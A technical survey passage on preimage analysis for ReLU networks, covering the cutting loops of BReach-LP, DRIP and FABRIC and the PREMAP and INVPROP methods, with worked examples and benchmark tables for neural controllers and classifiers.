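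Albool and Shoukry alternate the interval step with forward linear bounds, use these bounds to shrink the input box, and split the intervals of hidden neurons as well as inputs. In their experiments on image classifiers, this method produced non-empty under-approximations where the CROWN baseline found none. But it covered less of the preimage as the layers grew from 100 to 500 neurons. The share fell from 43–65% to 37–48% on one set of networks, and from 16–70% to 2–14% on the other. The reverse step is probably only part of the reason, because the number of splits stayed at about 400 and wider layers also loosen the forward bounds.

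### Networks built to have exact preimages

Some network designs avoid these difficulties. An invertible network assigns exactly one input to each output, but this rules out tasks such as classification, where many inputs should give the same answer. In an input-convex network, the inputs whose outputs fall below a given level form a convex set, so the network cannot represent a preimage with separate pieces. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* does not rely on invertible networks because requiring them would greatly restrict the systems that a verifier could analyse.

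Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, propose a model called TRIO that allows both many-to-one functions and separate pieces. It has a single output,

F(x) = minᵣ [βᵣ + φᵣ(dᵣ(x))],

where r runs over a finite number of components. Each component has a centre, and dᵣ(x) is the distance of x from that centre, measured so that points at equal distance form an ellipsoid. The number βᵣ is the component's lowest value. The function φᵣ starts at 0 and always increases with distance, and it can itself be a neural network.

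The minimum is at most g exactly when at least one component is at most g. Since φᵣ is increasing, this happens when

dᵣ(x) ≤ φᵣ⁻¹(g − βᵣ)

for some component with βᵣ ≤ g. The preimage of all outputs up to g is therefore a union of ellipsoids, and computing it requires only one radius per component. With one input, centres at −1 and 1, both βᵣ equal to 0 and φᵣ(t) = t, for example, the output is the distance to the nearer centre. The inputs with F(x) ≤ 0.5 are [−1.5, −0.5] and [0.5, 1.5].

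Hess and Feuerriegel prove that such a model can approximate any continuous function with one output on a closed and bounded domain as closely as desired. The number of components this takes is finite but may be large. The ellipsoids are also exact only for the trained model, which may differ from the function it was meant to learn. A condition such as 1 ≤ F(x) ≤ 1.02 is less convenient because it requires removing one union of ellipsoids from another. The method also cannot find the preimage of an existing ReLU network. Someone would have to train a TRIO model to replace the network, and a proof about the replacement would not apply to the original.

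## Shrinking the input region and running the cheap methods again

For an existing ReLU network, the simplest fix is to run the same bound propagation on a smaller input region. Back-substitution bounds the output by a linear function of the input. The verifier uses this bound and the output constraint to exclude inputs that cannot belong to the preimage, then recomputes the bounds on the remaining region and repeats.

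### From a linear bound to a half-space

Take one row of the output constraint, hᵀf(x) + e ≤ 0, where e is a number. Back-substitution over the current region C gives a vector m and a number q such that

mᵀx + q ≤ hᵀf(x) + e for all x in C.

For any x in the preimage, the right-hand side is at most 0, so mᵀx + q ≤ 0. This inequality defines a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary. The verifier intersects C with the half-spaces from all the rows and uses the result as its next region. Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei (2022) prove in *DRIP* that these regions never grow and always contain the preimage.

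Here we need the linear bound as a function of the input, because it shows which inputs might satisfy the constraint. A forward method would concretise the bound and keep only a number.

On the small network with s in [1, 1.02], the condition s ≥ 1 needs an upper bound on s, and s ≤ 1.02 needs a lower one. Over [−2, 2], the upper bound is 1.25x + 2.5. It must be at least 1, which gives x ≥ −1.2. With both slopes equal to 1, the lower bound is 2x + 1. It must be at most 1.02, which gives x ≤ 0.01. The upper end is now exact, and later rounds raise only the lower end:

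| Round | Region before | Upper bound on s | Region after |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | [−2, 2] | 1.25x + 2.5 | [−1.2, 0.01] |
| 2 | [−1.2, 0.01] | 0.843x + 1.0116 | [−0.014, 0.01] |
| 3 | [−0.014, 0.01] | 1.42x + 1.0058 | [−0.004, 0.01] |
| 4 | [−0.004, 0.01] | 1.71x + 1.0029 | [−0.0017, 0.01] |

After round 2, the second neuron is active and only the first still needs a relaxation. If the region is then [−a, 0.01], the next round replaces a with 0.01a/(0.02 + a), which is less than half of a. The region approaches the preimage [0, 0.01] but never reaches it. The first neuron therefore stays unstable, although the gap in its triangle shrinks towards zero.

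The alternating interval passes stopped at [−0.02, 0.02] on this problem, and with three copies of each neuron they made no progress. Copying neurons doesn't change the linear bounds, because identical neurons get identical lines, and dividing their output weights by the number of copies leaves the sum unchanged. For s ≥ 3, the first round gives x ≥ 0.4. Both neurons are then active, so the second round gives the exact preimage, [1, 2].

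The choice of slopes affects how much of the input region a bound cuts off. Suppose we require d ≥ 1, which holds on [0, 2]. Over [−2, 2], the upper bound on d is (0.75 − α₁)x + 1.5. The slope α₁ = 0.75 gives the best concrete bound, 1.5, but the linear bound is then the same for every x and cuts off nothing. CROWN's slope of 1 gives x ≤ 2, which also cuts off nothing, so the loop stops without shrinking the region. With α₁ = 0, the concrete bound is looser, at 3, but the linear bound gives x ≥ −2/3. The second neuron is active on the new region, and the next round gives the exact answer, x ≥ 0.

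### Why one input flatters the method

With a single input, each half-space moves one end of an interval, so every cut makes the box smaller. With two or more inputs, a half-space usually cuts the box at an angle. Suppose two inputs a and b lie in [−1, 1] and the constraint leaves only the points with 0 ≤ a + b ≤ 0.1. These points form a diagonal strip that covers about 5% of the square, but the strip runs from one corner to the opposite one, so the smallest box around it is still the whole square. A verifier that recomputes its bounds over this box gets the same bounds as before.

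More inputs make this problem worse. As with reverse intervals in wide layers, if n inputs contribute equally to the linear function, a half-space shrinks the box only when it restricts the function to the lowest or highest 1/n of its range.

An intersection of half-spaces is also convex, so the loop cannot separate a preimage into pieces. In Forets and Schilling's parabola example, the region can never shrink below the interval from −80.88 to 71.48, which contains both pieces of the preimage and the large gap between them.

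### A first region from the dynamics

Researchers who study neural controllers often have a better starting region than the whole domain, because they know how the controlled system moves and how strongly the controller can act on it. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* presents an algorithm, BReach-LP, that computes its first box from this knowledge alone by solving two linear programs per state variable. After CROWN has bounded the controller, BReach-LP solves two more per variable to shrink the box.

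One test system is a robot that moves in a plane and has to avoid the square obstacle [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. At each time step, the controller adds a velocity to the robot's position. If each component of the velocity is limited to [−1, 1], only states in [−2, 2] × [−2, 2] can reach the obstacle in one step, whatever the network outputs. This region is 4% of the area used to train the controller, [−10, 10] × [−10, 10].

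An image classifier has no known dynamics outside the network, so its first region is the whole domain. Even for a controller, the dynamics alone may not give a useful region. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, point out that a target set doesn't show which earlier states are realistic. If the calculation allows very high velocities, for example, the system could have reached the target from very far away. They therefore assume that the user supplies a set containing every state that can occur in practice.

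The robot example also shows why working backwards from an obstacle can help. Suppose the robot starts in front of the obstacle, and small differences in its position decide whether the controller steers it above or below. A forward method that uses one box per time step has to include both paths, so its box also covers the obstacle between them. BReach-LP computed boxes backwards from the obstacle for nine steps, and none of them intersected the starting set, which proved that the robot would avoid the obstacle during that time. This took 2.35 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the inconclusive forward calculation.

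To cover several time steps, BReach-LP uses each box it finds as the target for the step before. Each box contains some states that do not lead to the target, and these errors accumulate. A second algorithm, ReBReach-LP, reduces these errors by bounding the controller again over the boxes from BReach-LP, which are smaller than those based on control limits alone. It also requires each trajectory to pass through all the later boxes and end in the target.

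The test used a system with two state variables, controlled by a network with two hidden layers of five neurons. The error was the excess area of the final box divided by the area of the smallest box around the true set. ReBReach-LP reduced this error by 88%, from 21.96 to 2.74, which left a box almost four times as large as the smallest one. It took 3.4 seconds instead of 1.3.

Rober and colleagues later combined the two algorithms in HyBReach-LP, which balances precision and running time better. They also handled nonlinear dynamics by enclosing them between piecewise-linear functions and solving mixed-integer programs.

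### Repeating the cut within each time step

Everett and colleagues' DRIP algorithm starts from the same kind of box but repeats the cut several times before moving to an earlier time step. It treats the controller and the linear dynamics as one function and applies back-substitution to each side of the target set. Each side directly gives a half-space of earlier states, so many of the linear programs are unnecessary. The remaining region is a polytope, a bounded set described by finitely many linear inequalities.

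DRIP can recompute the bounds over the polytope itself instead of the box around it. Any point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. DRIP treats these weights as the input and adds a linear layer in front of the network to turn them into a state. Concretisation remains easy, because a linear function over such weights has its minimum at one of the corners. Back-substitution for the next half-space stops before it reaches the added layer, so the result is still a function of the state.

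The diagonal strip shows how much this can help. Its corners are (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1), where a + b is 0 or 0.1. A hidden neuron with pre-activation a + b therefore has bounds of 0 and 0.1 over the strip, so it is active there. Over the surrounding box, its bounds would be −2 and 2, which don't determine whether it is active.

Everett and colleagues tested these changes on the two-variable system used for ReBReach-LP. When they added only the loop and kept the boxes and linear programs, the results stopped improving after five rounds. Adding half-spaces from the target's sides made the sets for the first three time steps almost exact within five rounds. Using polytopes to recompute the bounds then tightened the last two sets. Compared with BReach-LP, the full method reduced the final error, measured as excess area, by a factor of 371 with a similar running time of about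 0.3 seconds.

They also applied DRIP to a controller with two hidden layers of ten neurons for the robot in the plane. They divided the obstacle into four parts and ran 15 rounds for each. The resulting over-approximation of the states that reach the obstacle in one step lay entirely inside the obstacle. A robot that starts outside the obstacle can therefore never enter it, so they did not need to examine earlier time steps.

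These systems have only two state variables. A box with n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, or about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The number of sides can also grow quickly over time. In two dimensions, with five rounds per time step, the polytope can have up to 24 sides after the first step. It then becomes the target for the second step, which can end with 124 sides. Everett and colleagues suggest replacing the polytope with a simpler set around it to limit this growth. They also describe a variant that avoids finding the corners by recomputing the bounds over a box, but this brings back the problem of diagonal strips.

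### The same loop with exact programs

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to nonlinear dynamics. Its algorithm, DRiPy, starts from the system's whole operating domain and does not need to know the control limits. It encloses the dynamics between piecewise-linear functions and encodes the ReLU network in a mixed-integer program. It then minimises and maximises each state variable to get a new box. DRiPy repeats these steps over the new box, where the enclosures can follow the dynamics more closely. It stops after ten rounds, or earlier if a round reduces the volume by only about 1%.

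This method keeps only the loop from the bound propagation methods and solves mixed-integer programs instead of propagating bounds. The table gives results for the medium-sized controllers after five time steps, and its volumes are comparable only within a row. The comparison method, HyBReach-MILP, comes from Rober and colleagues.

| System | State variables | HyBReach-MILP: volume (time) | DRiPy without the loop | DRiPy with the loop |
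|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cart (TORA) | 4 | 0.139 (1.1 s) | 0.157 (2.6 s) | 0.041 (5.2 s) |
| Car | 4 | 1,700 (4,981 s) | 151 (55 s) | 42 (125 s) |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 373,000 (1,903 s) | 25,700 (91 s) | 125 (1,060 s) |

For the aircraft, the loop reduced the volume about 200-fold but took more than eleven times as long. HyBReach-MILP often reached its time limit and returned unfinished bounds, which partly explains its poor results on the two harder systems.

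Akinwande and colleagues also compute under-approximations. They search the over-approximation for a box whose possible next states all lie in the target, and use a forward method to prove that they do. Starting from the over-approximation reduces the volume to search. For the aircraft, an earlier method that sampled the whole domain could not find a usable set with up to 50 million samples.

The full strategy, FABRIC, analyses most time steps forwards and only the last few backwards. It proves that a system avoids an obstacle by showing that the forward sets miss the obstacle and that the last forward set also misses the backward sets. FABRIC was four to seven times faster than forward analysis alone for the car, but about three times slower for the simple cart, because the backward calculation took longer than the time it saved.

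### Splitting the region and bounding from both sides

Zhang and colleagues' PREMAP framework also uses half-spaces from linear bounds, but gets smaller regions by splitting the domain. It computes both over- and under-approximations. For a constraint g(x) ≥ 0, a linear upper bound on g gives an over-approximation, because the bound is non-negative wherever g is. A linear lower bound gives an under-approximation, because g is non-negative wherever the bound is. With several constraints, PREMAP intersects their half-spaces.

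For s ≥ 3 on the small network, the upper bound 1.25x + 2.5 gives the over-approximation [0.4, 2]. The lower bound 2x + 1 gives the under-approximation [1, 2], which is exact. With lower slopes of 0, the lower bound would be 0 everywhere and the under-approximation would be empty.

The under-approximation for s in [1, 1.02] is empty even with slopes of 1, because the lower bound guarantees s ≥ 1 only when x ≥ 0 and the upper bound guarantees s ≤ 1.02 only when x ≤ −1.184. Splitting the domain at x = 0 solves this. Both neurons are active on [0, 2], so both approximations are exactly [0, 0.01]. On [−2, 0], only x = 0 remains. One split is enough because the first neuron happens to change sign at the midpoint of the domain.

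We can also cut the region before computing the under-approximation. After the first cut to [−1.2, 0.01], the upper bound on s is at most 1.02 everywhere in the region, and the lower bound is at least 1 for x ≥ 0. The under-approximation is then already exact, while the over-approximation still extends to −1.2.

PREMAP repeatedly splits the part of the domain where the approximation and the preimage appear to differ most in volume. It estimates this difference by sampling random points and counting how many lie in each set. Sampling errors may lead to poor splits, but they cannot make the approximation unsound, because the half-spaces come from proven bounds.

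To choose an input to split, PREMAP tries each one and computes the linear bounds on both halves. Early under-approximations are often empty, so comparing their volumes would not show which split brings them closest to the preimage. PREMAP instead uses a smooth score that also measures how close the sampled points come to satisfying the bounds. This score reduced the computation time for under-approximations of three controllers by 51% on average. PREMAP also uses a similar score to tune the slopes for volume instead of for the best concrete bound. On d ≥ 1, this would favour a slope of 0 over the slope of 0.75 that cut off nothing.

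PREMAP can instead split on the sign of an unstable neuron, choosing one that divides the sampled points as evenly as possible. The neuron is then linear on each side, but the boundary between the sides may be curved or bent in the input space. PREMAP describes this boundary with linear bounds on the neuron, and adds a tunable multiplier to the bounds so that they account for the sign condition.

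### Comparisons with exact preimages and INVPROP

In 2020, Matoba and Fleuret published an exact method that divides the domain into the pieces on which the network is linear. Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with this method and with INVPROP, which also uses the output constraint to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. They used the parking network, which has two inputs and 20 hidden neurons.

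Coverage is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the preimage, so 1 is ideal. PREMAP stopped once coverage reached 1.10 for an over-approximation or 0.90 for an under-approximation. The table gives averages over the four parking lots.

| Method | Over-approximation: coverage | Time (s) | Under-approximation: coverage | Time (s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact | 1 | 3,175 | 1 | 3,175 |
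| INVPROP | 1.059 | 0.840 | 0.909 | 2.403 |
| PREMAP | 1.081 | 1.148 | 0.945 | 1.120 |

INVPROP was better at over-approximation, the task its inventors designed it for. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to under-approximation by over-approximating the inputs that violate each constraint and keeping the rest. Both methods were more than a thousand times faster than the exact method, even on this very small network.

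A later experiment compared PREMAP with a newer version of INVPROP on controllers for balancing a pole (Cartpole), landing a spacecraft (Lunarlander) and flying an aircraft back into formation (Dubinsrejoin). The first two networks each have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the third has two of 256. The targets were 1.25 and 0.75.

| Controller | Approximation | INVPROP: coverage | Time (s) | PREMAP: coverage | Time (s) |
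|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cartpole | over | 1.119 | 224.7 | 1.242 | 5.8 |
| Cartpole | under | 0.760 | 19.8 | 0.766 | 13.3 |
| Lunarlander | over | 1.378 | 358.4 | 1.247 | 50.2 |
| Lunarlander | under | 0.756 | 325.2 | 0.759 | 8.1 |
| Dubinsrejoin | over | 1.876 | 361.2 | 1.232 | 8.8 |
| Dubinsrejoin | under | 0.441 | 360.7 | 0.765 | 12.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that PREMAP was both more precise and faster on all three controllers. But INVPROP's over-approximation for Cartpole was clearly tighter, though it took 39 times as long. PREMAP stopped soon after reaching its target, so we don't know how long it would have taken to match INVPROP's precision.

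PREMAP's advantage is large on the other two controllers. It probably comes more from choosing better splits than from the bounds, since INVPROP's bounds on hidden neurons use more information. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining PREMAP's splitting with INVPROP's bounds but did not test this.

### Limits in high dimensions

Input splitting works well for controllers with a few state variables. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, trying every input would be very demanding, and halving each pixel's interval once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Zhang and colleagues therefore split on neurons for image classifiers. On small control problems, neuron splitting needed many more pieces than input splitting (106 instead of 3 for one Cartpole region), because one input split can settle the signs of several neurons at once.

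PREMAP used neuron splitting on an MNIST classifier with six layers of 100 neurons to approximate the preimage, here the set of inputs near a given image that the network classifies correctly. When each pixel could change by up to 0.06, two polytopes covered the whole preimage. At 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09, PREMAP needed 40, 290 and 563 polytopes to cover 75% of it, and the 0.09 case took about six minutes. Without the multipliers for the sign conditions, it covered only 16.5% at 0.09.

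In another test, the pixels in a small patch could take any permitted value. PREMAP needed one polytope for a 3 × 3 patch in the centre of the image. For a 4 × 4 patch, it covered 42.7% of the preimage with 678 polytopes.

High coverage does not prove robustness. When every pixel could change by up to 0.04, a leading robustness verifier could not determine within its time limit whether the classification was always correct. PREMAP took three seconds to find an under-approximation that covered 100% of the region, but this percentage was an estimate from samples, which could have missed a small set of misclassified images.

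These image problems are also easier than finding a very small preimage. For two of the patch sizes, Zhang and colleagues found that the entire region already met the over-approximation target of 1.25, so the preimage filled at least 80% of that region. The preimage for s in [1, 1.02] fills only 0.25% of [−2, 2], so a thousand random points would land in it two or three times on average. If ten independent inputs each had to lie in such a narrow interval, random points would almost never land in the preimage. PREMAP could not then estimate where an under-approximation is missing volume until its splits had isolated a much smaller part of the domain.

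## Adding the output constraint to every neuron's bound

The cutting loop uses the output constraint only to shrink the input region. The smaller region tightens a hidden neuron's bounds only if the verifier can represent it in a form suited to bound propagation, such as a box or a polytope with few corners. INVPROP, the method of Kotha and colleagues, adds the constraint directly to the calculation of each bound.

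### A multiplier on the output constraint

Suppose we want the smallest x in [−2, 2] for which s ≥ 1, or 1 − s ≤ 0 in standard form. Choose any number γ ≥ 0. For an input in the preimage, 1 − s is zero or negative, so adding γ(1 − s) to x cannot increase it:

x ≥ x + γ(1 − s).

The right-hand side is a function of the input alone. If we find a lower bound on it over the whole domain, that number is also a lower bound on x over the preimage. Back-substitution can find one. Since s has a negative coefficient, we replace it by its upper bound, 1.25x + 2.5, and get

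x + γ(1 − s) ≥ (1 − 1.25γ)x − 1.5γ.

With γ = 0 the constraint disappears, and the minimum is −2, the lower edge of the domain. For γ up to 0.8, the minimum is at x = −2 and equals γ − 2. For larger γ, it is at x = 2 and equals 2 − 4γ. The best choice is therefore γ = 0.8, which gives x ≥ −1.2, the same as the first cut in the loop. Choosing γ = 1.2 gives −2.8, a valid but useless lower bound.

The added term penalizes inputs that violate the constraint. At x = −2, for example, s is 0, so with γ = 0.8 the term raises the objective from −2 to −1.2.

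If no input satisfies the constraint, the bound can grow without limit. For example, s ≥ 6 is impossible on this domain, and the same calculation gives a lower bound on x of 2 + γ for every γ above 0.8. No x can satisfy all of these bounds, so the preimage is empty.

For the upper end of the preimage of [1, 1.02], we minimise −x and put the multiplier on s − 1.02 ≤ 0. With both lower slopes equal to 1 and a multiplier of 0.5, this gives x ≤ 0.01, which is exact. In general γ is a vector with one entry for each row of the output constraint, and the inequality becomes

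cᵀx ≥ cᵀx + γᵀ(Hf(x) + d).

### From the linear program to a recursion

Kotha and colleagues derive the method from a linear program that minimises cᵀx over the input box, subject to the equations of the linear layers, the triangle relaxation of each unstable neuron and the output constraint. Minimising and maximising a hidden neuron's pre-activation instead gives its bounds, but repeatedly solving these two programs for every neuron would take too long. They therefore use the dual problem, in which any permitted multipliers give a sound lower bound.

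The derivation first merges H and d into the network's last layer. If the network has m hidden layers, this makes HW and Hb + d the weights and constants of layer m + 1, whose values must all be at most 0. Kotha and colleagues then attach a vector νₖ to the equations of layer k, further multipliers to the three sides of each triangle, and γ to the output constraint. The hidden values zₖ and aₖ are now free variables. If one of them had a non-zero coefficient, the minimum would be −∞, so every such coefficient has to be zero. These equations determine almost all the multipliers, starting at the output:

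νₘ₊₁ = −γ,  ν̂ₖ = νₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁.

The second equation carries the values back through a linear layer. At the ReLUs of layer k, the rule depends on the neuron's intermediate bounds l and u:

| Neuron | Its entry in νₖ |
|---|---:|
| inactive | 0 |
| active | ν̂ |
| unstable, ν̂ not negative | ν̂ · u/(u − l) |
| unstable, ν̂ negative | αν̂ |

Here α is again the lower slope, between 0 and 1. The triangle has two lower sides, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, and in the dual problem α is also the share of their combined multiplier that goes to a ≥ z.

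The bound is then

min over the input box of (cᵀ − ν₁ᵀW₁)x, minus Σₖ νₖᵀbₖ, plus Σ ul · max(ν̂, 0)/(u − l),

where the last sum runs over the unstable neurons. Each of its terms is zero or negative, and its size is the largest gap in the neuron's triangle multiplied by ν̂. The minimum over the box is the usual concretisation, so the calculation needs no solver.

On the small network with γ = 0.8, the recursion starts at −0.8. The expression 1 − s has weight −1 on both hidden outputs, so ν̂ is 0.8 for both neurons. The upper lines have slopes 0.5 and 0.75, so ν₁ = (0.4, 0.6). The coefficient of x is 1 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 0. The layer constants contribute 0.2 and the two triangle gaps contribute −0.8 · 1.75 = −1.4, for a total of −1.2, as before.

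This is ordinary back-substitution with the signs reversed, since ν̂ is the negative of the coefficient Aₖ. With γ = 0, all the values after the neuron being bounded are zero, so the recursion effectively starts at that neuron and gives the ordinary forward bound with tunable slopes. Because γ = 0 is always allowed, the best γ gives a bound at least as tight as forward propagation with the same intermediate bounds. The best α and γ together give the same value as the linear program.

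The right-hand side of the inequality for cᵀx is also the output of a larger network, which contains f and a linear connection from the input straight to the output. When the verifier bounds a hidden neuron, this skip connection starts at the neuron's layer instead. An existing forward verifier can handle such a network if it adds up the coefficients from both paths. Kotha and colleagues built their method on existing tools this way and have since added it to the verifier α,β-CROWN.

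### What hidden neurons gain

INVPROP and the cutting loop give much the same bounds with a single input, but their bounds differ if we replace x by the sum of two inputs p and q, each in [−1, 1]. The hidden neurons become z1 = p + q and z2 = p + q + 1, and s must again lie in [1, 1.02]. The preimage is the diagonal strip 0 ≤ p + q ≤ 0.01, and the smallest box around it is again the whole square.

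The first half-space from the loop, p + q ≥ −1.2, therefore doesn't shrink the input box. A verifier that recomputes the hidden bounds over this box still gets [−2, 2] for z1.

INVPROP makes z1 the objective. The lower bound on z1 + γ(1 − s) is (1 − 1.25γ)(p + q) − 1.5γ, and γ = 0.8 again gives −1.2. This bound belongs to the neuron, so the verifier can use it in the neuron's triangle even though p and q still range over the whole square. The tighter triangles then give a better bound in the next sweep:

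| Sweeps completed | Bounds on z1 | Bounds on z2 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | [−2, 2] | [−1, 3] |
| 1 | [−1.2, 0.01] | [−0.2, 1.01] |
| 2 | [−0.014, 0.01] | [0.986, 1.01] |
| 3 | [−0.004, 0.01] | [0.996, 1.01] |
| 4 | [−0.0017, 0.01] | [0.998, 1.01] |

DRIP can get similar bounds here by working with the corners of the strip, but INVPROP does not need any corners.

After the first sweep, the bounds hold only on the preimage, so a verifier must not reuse them for a different output constraint. At p = q = 1, for example, z1 is 2, above its new upper bound of 0.01, and the upper line for ReLU(z1) gives about 0.03 when ReLU(z1) is 2. This input is outside the preimage because s is 5 there. For inputs in the preimage, every triangle is correct, so the resulting bounds are too.

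The method also tunes α and γ together for the bound it wants. On the original network with d ≥ 1, tuning the slope for the best concrete bound on d gave α₁ = 0.75 and a half-space that cut off nothing. INVPROP instead maximises the minimum of

(1 − γ(0.75 − α₁))x − 0.5γ.

The best values are α₁ = 0 and γ = 4/3, which give x ≥ −2/3, the same cut that the loop made with a slope of 0.

### Sweeping from the last layer to the first

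INVPROP still needs forward bounds that are quick to compute as a starting point. It computes the hidden bounds with intervals, then tightens them by back-substitution. Kotha and colleagues found that this made the total running time considerably shorter than starting from intervals alone. All slopes start at 0.5 and all multipliers at 0.025.

The algorithm then visits each layer from the last hidden layer back to the input. In each layer, it tunes the lower and upper bounds of all neurons in parallel by gradient ascent. Every bound has its own α and γ, because a multiplier that suits one neuron may be poor for another. After each gradient step, the algorithm resets any slope or multiplier that has left its permitted range. The verifier uses each improved bound in the triangles for later calculations.

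Starting with the last layers is a natural choice, since the output constraint reaches an earlier neuron only through the relaxations of later ones. But one sweep isn't enough, because the later layers' bounds also depend on the early layers' relaxations, which the sweep tightens last. In Kotha and colleagues' ten-step control problem, the large gains from repeated passes took roughly 60 iterations.

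The hidden bounds depend on the output constraint but not on the direction c, so once the verifier has them, it can find a half-space for any c with little extra work. For problems with two inputs, Kotha and colleagues use 40 directions, each rotated by 9° from the one before. Every tenth iteration, they run ten extra tuning steps on the half-spaces alone, then check whether the half-spaces are still moving. When the movement becomes minimal, the algorithm stops or splits the input domain.

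The choice of directions affects how closely the final description fits the preimage. In the strip example, the directions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give a thin strip very close to the preimage, while the four directions parallel to the axes give the whole square, however tight the hidden bounds are.

### Controllers many steps before a collision

Kotha and colleagues' two-variable system with a rectangular obstacle is a double integrator. Its state is a position and a velocity, and the controller chooses the acceleration. They wrote one time step, including the controller, as a network with layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons. To go back ten steps, they chained ten copies and merged neighbouring linear layers, which left 21 layers.

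In such a network, the current state must pass unchanged through the controller's ReLUs. If M is a lower bound on a value v, then v = ReLU(v − M) + M. This ReLU is always active, so it needs no relaxation. Interval propagation is enough to find M.

BReach-LP replaces the target with a box after every step, so errors in the shape of the intermediate sets accumulate. INVPROP reuses the hidden bounds from the previous, shorter chain, but it avoids this accumulation by tuning the new layers against the original obstacle.

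Kotha and colleagues compared the method with ReBReach-LP, which they describe as the best method available for this problem. Their measure is the volume of the over-approximation divided by the volume of the preimage, both estimated from a million sampled inputs:

| Method | Input domain split | Volume ratio | Time (s) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ReBReach-LP | yes | 4,021.47 | 42.86 |
| INVPROP | no | 1.46 | 17.89 |

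INVPROP's set was more than 2,700 times smaller, and the calculation was about 2.4 times faster. The experiments ran on CPUs, so the speedup did not come from using a GPU. Part of the reduction in volume probably comes from the 40 half-spaces, which can fit a thin, slanted preimage much more closely than a box can.

The comparison also leaves out DRIP, the strongest of the earlier cutting methods. Kotha and colleagues say that DRIP's implementation became numerically unstable over ten time steps and that INVPROP did better in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. The factor of 2,700 is therefore measured against a weaker method, and we do not know how much of the advantage would remain against a stable version of DRIP.

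The second control problem involved a quadrotor with six state variables, three of which give its position. Its combined network had layers of 26, 26, 9, 9 and 3 neurons. The aim was to show that the quadrotor never hits a box-shaped obstacle when it starts from a given small range of states. Kotha and colleagues looked for the tightest box around the dangerous positions, which can be described with only six half-spaces. They ran ReBReach-LP once with the whole obstacle as its target and once with the obstacle divided into 15,625 parts.

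| Method | Parts of the obstacle | Volume of the box | Time (s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ReBReach-LP | 1 | 64 | 11.8 |
| ReBReach-LP | 15,625 | 0.064 | 662.2 |
| INVPROP | 1 | 0.0000249 | 213.8 |

These volumes imply that INVPROP's box is about 2,570 times smaller than the better of the other two. Kotha and colleagues give a factor of 257 in the text of the paper and repeat it in the introduction of the published conference version. The two figures differ by a factor of ten, so either the table or the text probably has a misplaced decimal point. INVPROP was also 3.1 times faster according to the table, but 3.29 times faster according to the text. Its box is much smaller on either reading, but we can't tell how much looseness remains without the volume of the true preimage.

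### Inputs that a classifier treats as familiar

A classifier should detect when an input is unlike anything in its training data. One approach adds an output score for unfamiliar inputs and trains it on artificial examples far from the real data. To test this, we can look for all inputs that the network classifies as familiar. If any are far from the training data, the extra score has failed on those inputs.

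Kotha and colleagues tried this on a classifier with two inputs and two ordinary classes, which had learned from two clusters of points. It treats an input as familiar if the larger of the two class scores, y0 and y1, exceeds the score for unfamiliar inputs, y2. The maximum isn't linear, so the condition doesn't have the form that INVPROP requires. They therefore rewrote it as

max(y0, y1) = ReLU(y0 − y1) + y1

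and added another ReLU layer to the network. The scores that had to pass through this layer unchanged used the same shift by M as the controller's state.

The resulting network had layers of 200, 200, 3 and 2 neurons. The comparison method solved mixed-integer programs, and both methods used 40 half-spaces.

| Method | Input domain split | Volume ratio | Time (s) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mixed-integer programs | no | 1.47 | 1,562.26 |
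| INVPROP | no | 4.39 | 3.77 |
| INVPROP | into four quadrants | 1.14 | 12.02 |

The first row still has a ratio of 1.47 although its ReLUs are exact, because the preimage is not convex and any intersection of half-spaces that contains it must also cover the indentations in its outline. Using only 40 directions may also raise the ratio slightly. The increase from 1.47 to 4.39 comes from INVPROP's triangle relaxations and any incomplete tuning.

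Splitting the domain into quadrants reduces both errors. The verifier encloses the part of the preimage in each quadrant separately, so the union of the four sets need not be convex. The hidden bounds are also tighter over a smaller domain. INVPROP with four quadrants therefore gave a tighter result than exact programs on the whole domain, in less than 1% of the time. INVPROP ran on a graphics processor, which may account for part of the difference in time. Exact programs on the same four quadrants would probably be at least as tight, but Kotha and colleagues do not report this.

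### Cost and remaining looseness

Kotha and colleagues state that the computation needed to refine all the hidden bounds grows quadratically with the depth of the network. Full CROWN's computation also grows quadratically, but its recursion is short for a neuron in an early layer, while INVPROP's always runs from the output through the whole network. For a network with K layers including the output, INVPROP takes K² layer steps to bound every hidden layer and the input, while full CROWN takes K(K + 1)/2. For K = 10, that is 100 steps instead of 55. INVPROP also has to repeat its steps until the bounds settle, which adds more computation than the longer recursion does.

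To save computation, a verifier can use the output constraint to tighten bounds only in the layers closest to the output. The earlier layers then keep the wide bounds computed over the whole input domain. This approach seems better suited to robustness problems, where the input region is already small, than to finding a preimage in a large domain.

The shape of the result is also a problem in high dimensions. A box needs two half-spaces per input, which is manageable for thousands of inputs. Kotha and colleagues expect the method to struggle with more complicated shapes such as spheres, which need many more half-spaces. A box may also fit the preimage poorly, as it did for the diagonal strip. Splitting the input domain helps with a few inputs but may not scale to many. In the comparison with PREMAP, INVPROP's splitting was already slow for controllers with several state variables.

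A neuron can remain unstable even after the sweeps converge, as the first neuron does in the strip example. The error soon becomes negligible there, but it can stay substantial in a larger network, where many neurons have loose relaxations at once, as in the detector, whose ratio is 4.39.

### Cheaper and more general versions

The time this tuning takes matters most inside branch and bound, where a verifier would have to repeat the tuning for a very large number of cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing verifiers usually compute the hidden bounds once at the start and then tune only the output bounds. Its method tightens the hidden bounds in each case without a new back-substitution.

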